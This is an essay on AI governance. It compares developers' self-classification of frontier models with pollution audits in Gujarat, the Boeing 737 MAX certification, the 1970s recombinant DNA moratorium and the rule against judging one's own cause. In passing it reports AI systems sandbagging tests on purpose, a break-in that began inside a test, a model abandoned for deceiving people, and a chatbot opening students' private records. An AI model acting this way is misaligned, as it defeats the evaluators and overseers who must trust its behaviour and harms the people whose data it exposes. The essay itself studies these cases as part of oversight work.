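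Working with the regulator, the economists ran an experiment on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
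- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers took repeat measurements at some of those factories too, which showed how far ordinary audits differed from the truth. The table gives the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys at these factories. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

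| Reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Auditors were evidently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The new system made such false passes about 80 per cent less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that did not pay them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

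Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this gap, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports exposed mainly the dirtiest factories to severe penalties, which gave them a reason to pollute less. The regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70 per cent of the time.

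This is unusually good evidence about who should choose and pay an AI evaluator, because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the two systems. But they tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered on its own. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund might achieve much less if nobody repeated their tests. The Accord requires none of the four changes, and an honest auditor's bad report may have no consequences.

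Some of the package would be hard to copy for AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number, so a large gap suggests somebody cheated or made a mistake. METR got answers between 1.1 and 2.9 from the same Anthropic data by changing its assumptions, so two honest AI evaluators could disagree widely. Repeat checks would work better for simple results, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests.

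Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, far more than the number of organisations that can examine a frontier model. An AI evaluator needs weeks to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors who need time to learn about a client, such as accountants who must learn its books.

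### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design, but the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking themselves. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the agency delegates this work because its staff is limited and the people who know a new aircraft best work for the company that designed it. Regulators in other countries delegate too, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years.

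Under the system the FAA set up in 2005, some Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorized representatives". They checked on the FAA's behalf that Boeing's designs met the rules, while Boeing continued to pay them. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

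Delegation seemed to be working. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. The committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. The committee found several occasions when Boeing employees knew something that the FAA should have heard:

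- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
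- In 2015, a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, one asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing kept the single sensor, and the FAA did not hear about the second concern from the representative who raised it.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later, it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change.

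On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. Airlines kept flying the MAX, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already stopped its flights.

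Democratic staff wrote the committee's report in harsh language, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, test records and surveys. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported feeling "undue pressure". The Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not give these employees enough independence.

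The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In many cases, the representatives broke no rule by staying silent, because nobody had required them to pass the information on. A developer that follows its safety framework exactly could make the same kind of mistake.

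Boeing's classification of MCAS probably did the most damage. The company did not label the software safety-critical, and the committee thought that doing so would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. Boeing therefore influenced how carefully the FAA examined its software. An AI regulator would have the same weakness if it examined only the models that developers had classified as dangerous. The European Commission can avoid this because it can put a model in its strictest class without waiting for the developer.

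Boeing was also racing Airbus, whose A320neo had put it under heavy financial pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one part of its testing to save money. Even if the government had taken back all the work, it might not have resisted such pressure. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions, including lightning protection on the 787.

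#### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that the FAA must now directly approve each employee who works on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's summary of the law, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), adds that FAA advisers will monitor these employees at certain manufacturers and that the agency must audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years. That is a long interval, since Boeing developed the MAX and won its approval in less than six. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA can also fine supervisors who put undue pressure on the unit's members, and that the law ordered an independent review of Boeing's unit. The law itself, the U.S.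 Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, includes a section on disclosing safety-critical information, the sort of duty that was missing when Boeing kept the ten-second test to itself.

The FAA still relies on Boeing to certify its own new aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, reported in July that the agency had again let the company issue the certificates that declare each new 737 MAX or 787 fit to fly, after reviewing its production and quality systems for eight months. These certificates cover individual aircraft, whereas the MCAS failures concerned the approval of a design. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts* (2026) confirms that the authority covers all new aircraft of both types. In October, the FAA approved another version of the MAX after years of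 delay, and the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

The FAA can give a manufacturer responsibility for checking its own products, take it away and return it after a review. No American agency has that power over an AI developer's classifications. Supporters of an aviation-style regulator for AI can cite this power and the decades of very safe flying under delegation. But the regulator would depend on developers' expertise even more than the FAA depends on Boeing's, and the MAX shows that legal powers help little if an agency does not know what to ask.

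Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Engineers have more than a century of experience with aircraft failures, and investigators can usually recover wreckage and flight data after a crash. Airlines know where all their aircraft are, so grounding an aircraft model stops the danger. An AI developer cannot shut down stolen copies of a model, or recall a virus that someone made with the model's help. Even with aviation's advantages, the FAA did not ground the MAX until after a second crash, more than four months after the first.

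### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a laboratory strain carrying tumour-virus genes or antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. The National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a group to study the problem, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

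The group met in April 1974 and published its conclusions that July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes the first type as making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, and the second as working with animal tumour viruses. Other work with the new technique could continue.

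Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that it was "universally observed". Nobody can be certain of this, because a secret experiment might have left no trace. Still, the scientists gave up work they wanted to do, although no accident had happened and no law required them to.

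In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California. (Time counts 134 scientists.) They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought some experiments were still too dangerous. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued its own guidelines and made them a condition of its grants.

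#### Why the halt held

Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Berg's group included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had much to lose from a delay. Less prominent scientists could not easily argue that the inventors were exaggerating the danger.

Scientists also had little to gain by breaking the moratorium. No company yet sold a product made this way, and scientists earned credit mainly by publishing, so anyone who wanted recognition for a forbidden experiment would have had to admit to it. They did compete, sometimes fiercely, to make discoveries first, but the moratorium covered only part of their work, and they expected a conference to reconsider it within months. Once the guidelines were in place, the NIH could also cut off a laboratory's funding.

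AI developers are in a different position. They can profit from a model without publishing how they trained it, and can use it privately to build the next one. Their money comes from customers and investors, so no single funder can enforce a rule on all of them. The conditions that favoured a halt in biology did not last long. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH could not impose its guidelines on companies that took none of its money. This suggests a voluntary halt is easiest before an industry has much to sell, and AI passed that stage long ago.

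#### The experts set the terms

Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The people on Berg's committee worked in the field they were judging, and at Asilomar, researchers who wanted to restart their experiments helped decide which precautions were good enough. They also chose which questions to consider. They concentrated on whether dangerous bacteria might escape from a laboratory, and largely left out biological weapons and whether people should alter living things at all.

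The scientists had a reasonable defence. In 1974, few other people understood the technique well enough to see the danger, and waiting for a disinterested group to learn about it could have meant waiting until after an accident. Their warning was also credible because it went against their short-term interest, but the public had much less reason to trust them about when the danger was over. The NIH then took over the rules, but it was not disinterested either, because its job was to promote the research it was now restricting.

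The epidemic that people feared never came, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or the experiments may have been safer than they looked. Biologists could investigate this gradually by working with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms and checking whether the bacteria could survive outside them.

AI developers also try to test dangerous abilities in isolation, but the method is less reliable for them. GPT-6 Astra could do badly in a test on purpose, which bacteria cannot do, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test. To copy Asilomar, developers would therefore need better ways to contain and test their models before they could agree, as the biologists did, on which experiments were safe enough to resume.

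## How far is a developer like a judge in his own cause?

A developer that classifies its own model is a judge in its own cause, as were the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974. But a developer differs from Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor who owned shares in a canal company, and some of the differences affect which remedy would work.

### Where the comparison holds

Vermeule describes the maxim as having a core and a periphery. The core case is a judge who is a party to the lawsuit. The cases further out are, in order, a judge with money at stake, a judge whose friends or relatives have money at stake, and a judge whose ruling might increase the power of the courts. A developer is close to the core. Amodei, for example, approves Anthropic's classifications, runs the company that sells the models, and owns part of it, whereas Cottenham only owned shares.

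Such a stake can influence people who don't intend to lie. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt have no part in the decision, like the outvoted minority in Madison's example of taxes. They also have little reason to believe a favourable verdict from the model's own developer. Take Care discussed the similar case of a president who ends an investigation into himself, which would not convince doubters. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, although the finding is probably correct.

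Outsiders can remain unaware of a system's failures even when its developers act in good faith. August (2026), a professional AI auditor, describes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it and kept no official record, because no rule required one. August concludes that what outsiders learn about a system's failures "generally depends on the goodwill of the people who built it".

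### Where a developer has more power than a judge

A developer can change the rules it applies to itself, whereas Cottenham could not rewrite the law to help the canal company in which he owned shares. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold shortly before a close decision under it, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Both changes may have been improvements, but a judge who could make such changes in the middle of a case would be hard to trust even if he had no financial interest in the outcome.

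A developer may therefore be more like an American government agency, which also makes the rules it applies. Vermeule notes that federal law requires agencies to use different staff to investigate cases and to judge them, but exempts the officials at the top. Similarly, Anthropic separates its testers from their internal critics, but the same two executives approve the classification and propose changes to the policy. But an agency's heads work under a statute they cannot amend, and courts can overturn their decisions.

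A developer also produces the evidence. It designs the tests and decides how hard to look for a dangerous ability and when it has looked enough. In an ordinary trial, each side brings its own witnesses and can question the other's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hobbes's argument that each side has an equal claim to judge applies only when there are opposing sides, and a developer classifying a model has no opposing party. The decision is more like Madison's example of a law on private debts, which affects large groups of people without putting any of them on trial. Vermeule calls Madison's use of the maxim at least doubly metaphorical, and the same is true of applying it to developers.

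Judging its own systems is more dangerous when a developer has no opponent. Bonham could sue the College of Physicians, but people who might die in an epidemic three years from now cannot challenge a developer, because they do not know who they are. An opponent usually appears only after the damage, as Hugging Face did. Someone could have the job of arguing that each model is dangerous. Anthropic's internal critics do some of this, but they work for the company whose case they are supposed to attack.

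Courts also mostly decide what has already happened, whereas a developer has to predict what strangers will do with a model they have never used. A judge with no stake would be uncertain about this too, so replacing the developer would remove less error than replacing Cottenham did. But uncertainty also leaves more room for bias, because nobody can show that a convenient guess was wrong.

Developers can correct such guesses only slowly from experience. Suppose a developer thinks each of its models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the true figure is 5 per cent. It would still have about a 60 per cent chance of releasing ten models without a disaster, compared with 90 per cent if its estimate were right. Someone who at first thought the two estimates equally likely should still give the higher one a 40 per cent chance after ten safe releases.

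Finally, a developer's staff could die in the worst disasters they worry about, while judges rarely suffer from their own mistakes. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help those who sincerely underestimate the danger, and it is weaker for those who think a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Airline pilots die in crashes with their passengers, yet they still need a doctor to certify that they are fit to fly.

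### Locke's three requirements in December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". This closely resembles Locke's list of what people lack without a government, although he wanted a power that could act against an offender, not just clarity about who decides. The table applies his list to the main arrangements.

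| Arrangement | Known law | Indifferent judge | Power to carry out the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Published, but the developer can change it | No | Only the developer's power over itself |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No binding standard | Partly; it owns no shares but needs Anthropic's permission to stay | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Yes for the basic duties; developers first define acceptable risk | Largely; the Commission does not sell models | Yes on the EU market; doubtful before release |
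| California's SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it | A court, but only on whether the developer obeyed the law | Fines, but no power to halt |
| California v. OpenAI | General law, with no settled standard for AI tests | Yes | Yes, if California wins |
| US export controls | No published standard for a safe model | Doubtful; the government wants powerful models too | Yes against foreign use, if lawful |
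| White House Accord | General promises; companies write the detailed standards | An auditor whom the company chooses | No |
| China's filing rule | Yes, mainly for content | No; the government protects its own authority | Yes, before public launch |

The EU comes closest to supplying all three, at least for models on sale. No arrangement clearly supplies them for models that a developer is still training or uses only internally. People harmed by a model can go to court, so developers and the public are not quite in Locke's state of nature, but a court that acts only after a disaster is a poor substitute for a judge who could have prevented it.

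Some developers have asked for more. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals would let the US government block training as well as releases. They would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The proposals would supply enforcement power and some of the law, but Congress would still have to find an impartial judge. Congress may not act soon. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the Accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them.

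### The best defence of self-judging

Defenders of the present system can appeal to the rule of necessity, which *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums up in a court's words: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". Developers have the models, the computers and most of the experts, so perhaps nobody else could judge their models, and a biased judge may be better than none.

Vermeule's argument about expertise supports letting developers judge their own systems. In one of his examples, medieval English courts chose jurors from the neighbourhood, while modern courts exclude jurors who already know about the case. Modern jurors are less biased but start out knowing less. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar point in favour of letting developers build the safety argument for their own systems. They can choose the methods that suit each system, and the approach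 uses their "expertise and resources".

The defence that developers know their own systems best is a serious one. The FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing knew its aircraft best, and an agency that took over every AI test tomorrow would probably do many of them badly.

But the rule of necessity covers only what nobody else can do. In *Dimes*, it excused Cottenham's signature but not his judgment, because other judges could hear the case. By the same reasoning, a developer may have to run many of the tests on an unreleased model, but that does not entitle it to set the threshold, decide whether the results cross it, or make the final decision on release.

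Other judges may already exist. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, SecureBio, another evaluator called Apollo Research, and the large security and audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system "requires and rewards independent evaluation". The commentary is optimistic about how many evaluators are available. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) reports that METR tells reporters it has about 35 employees. But a law and a budget could reduce the shortage, so it is a weak excuse for leaving things as they are.

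Developers also help to create the necessity. A developer is often the only one able to judge its model because it decides who else may see the evidence, whereas the Justices in *United States v. Will* had not arranged to be the only people who could decide about their pay. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three members of METR's staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. Four days earlier, Abdullahi (2026) had reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company was giving METR's researchers access to its internal systems. Anthropic could evidently have offered more access all along.

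Some restrictions on outside access are harder to avoid. A developer should not hand out instructions for weapons, and every extra person with access to the weights makes theft a little easier. These risks justify choosing outsiders carefully and making them keep secrets, but not excluding them all. A developer that shuts out every other judge should not be able to use their absence to justify judging its own case, just as criminal courts often refuse a defence of necessity to someone who caused the emergency.

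Vermeule's own method also favours outside checks here. He advises designers of institutions to ask whether the benefits of one more precaution outweigh its drawbacks, given the precautions they already have, and he expects each addition to help less than the last. Members of Congress who set their own pay already face voters and newspapers, so another safeguard might add little. A developer's classification of its own AI system faces few checks, so the next one is likely to help a lot.

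### Who would judge the judges?

Nobody available to judge a developer is entirely disinterested. Governments want powerful models, competitors want customers, and auditors want to be hired again.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that even a nonprofit like METR is independent enough. METR shares a building with some AI companies' staff and gets free use of AI models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also got $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits that nobody can prove this money was always meant for METR, and praises METR for disclosing its staff's social ties to AI companies. But Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

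Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks pay will undermine embedded evaluators whoever they are. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Banks also have supervisors working alongside their staff, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

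Two months after Karpf and Gyges wrote in September, METR disputed Anthropic's public claims about the speed of its research and criticised the removal of evidence. An evaluator with some ties to a developer can therefore still contradict it. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and Karpf and Gyges are right that it could refuse next time.

One answer to this problem is to look for the judge with the smallest stake. Another is to accept that every judge has a stake and choose several whose interests conflict. If Congress and the courts each interpret the Constitution for themselves, Vermeule writes, that puts "several foxes in charge of several henhouses", which may work if the foxes check one another. Madison hoped in *The Federalist 51* that ambition would counteract ambition in the same way. Vermeule thinks Madison's argument fails, because officials may pursue their own or their party's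 interests instead of their institution's, and nothing guarantees that the competition will produce good decisions.

His criticism also applies to AI. The National Security Agency may want a strong hacking model as much as the developer does, so adding it as a second judge may not provide much opposition. An insurer would be a better opponent, since it would have to pay for the damage if a model were wrongly cleared. The Fortune commentary argues that independent verification could make such insurance possible. However, no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

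The value of having several evaluators depends partly on how many must agree to halt a model. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can halt a model, only about 3 per cent of dangerous models get through, but 27 per cent of safe ones are stopped. If two must agree, 22 per cent of dangerous models get through and only 3 per cent of safe ones are stopped. A sensible compromise might let any evaluator order a short halt but require two for a long one.

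These figures depend on the evaluators making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same evidence from the developer, and that evidence fails to show the danger in a tenth of dangerous models, then at least a tenth will get through however many evaluators there are. Giving evaluators direct access to the model is therefore more useful than adding another evaluator who relies on the same evidence.

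Courts combine opposed interests with a disinterested judge, who decides after hearing two openly partisan lawyers argue. Europe's procedure for classifying models has part of this structure, because the developer argues and the Commission decides, but nobody has the regular job of arguing against the developer.

### Why a halt is easier to believe than a clearance

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), which Vermeule cites, the Supreme Court held that a trial was unfair because the judge made money by convicting the defendant. A defendant the judge acquitted would have had no reason to complain. A judge with a stake in the outcome is suspect mainly when he decides in his own favour, which for a developer usually means judging a model safe.

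Suppose one model in five is dangerous. An impartial developer would halt 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. A developer that prefers to sell halts only 50 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the safe ones. If halts also bring good publicity, it still halts 50 per cent of the dangerous ones, but now 10 per cent of the safe ones too. An outsider who knows these invented rates but sees only the verdict can work out how likely the model is to be dangerous:

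| Developer | Chance of danger after a halt | Chance of danger after a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 69% | 3% |
| Prefers to sell | 86% | 11% |
| Prefers to sell, but halts bring publicity | 56% | 12% |

Because a developer is biased towards selling its system, its decision to halt the system is more convincing and its decision to clear it is less so. The publicity a halt can bring makes the halt less convincing, but it doesn't make a clearance any more believable.

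Critics think publicity and commercial advantage explain much of developers' warnings about AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture after the November essay. According to VandeHei and Allen, he added that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

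The best way to tell a sincere warning from an advertisement is to look at what the developer gave up. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as dangerous and then sold it with safeguards, which involved some expense but kept the revenue. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to well-known partners, which gave up more but also made the model look impressive. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived people, a reason that makes poor advertising, so the decision is better evidence of concern.

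Outside reviewers have limited time, so they should spend most of it on decisions to clear a model or to resume work on one. A developer could be allowed to halt a model on its own but need somebody else's agreement to release it or restart its training. This rule would need exceptions, because a sudden withdrawal could hurt a hospital that relies on the model, and competitors who halt together may be protecting their profits.
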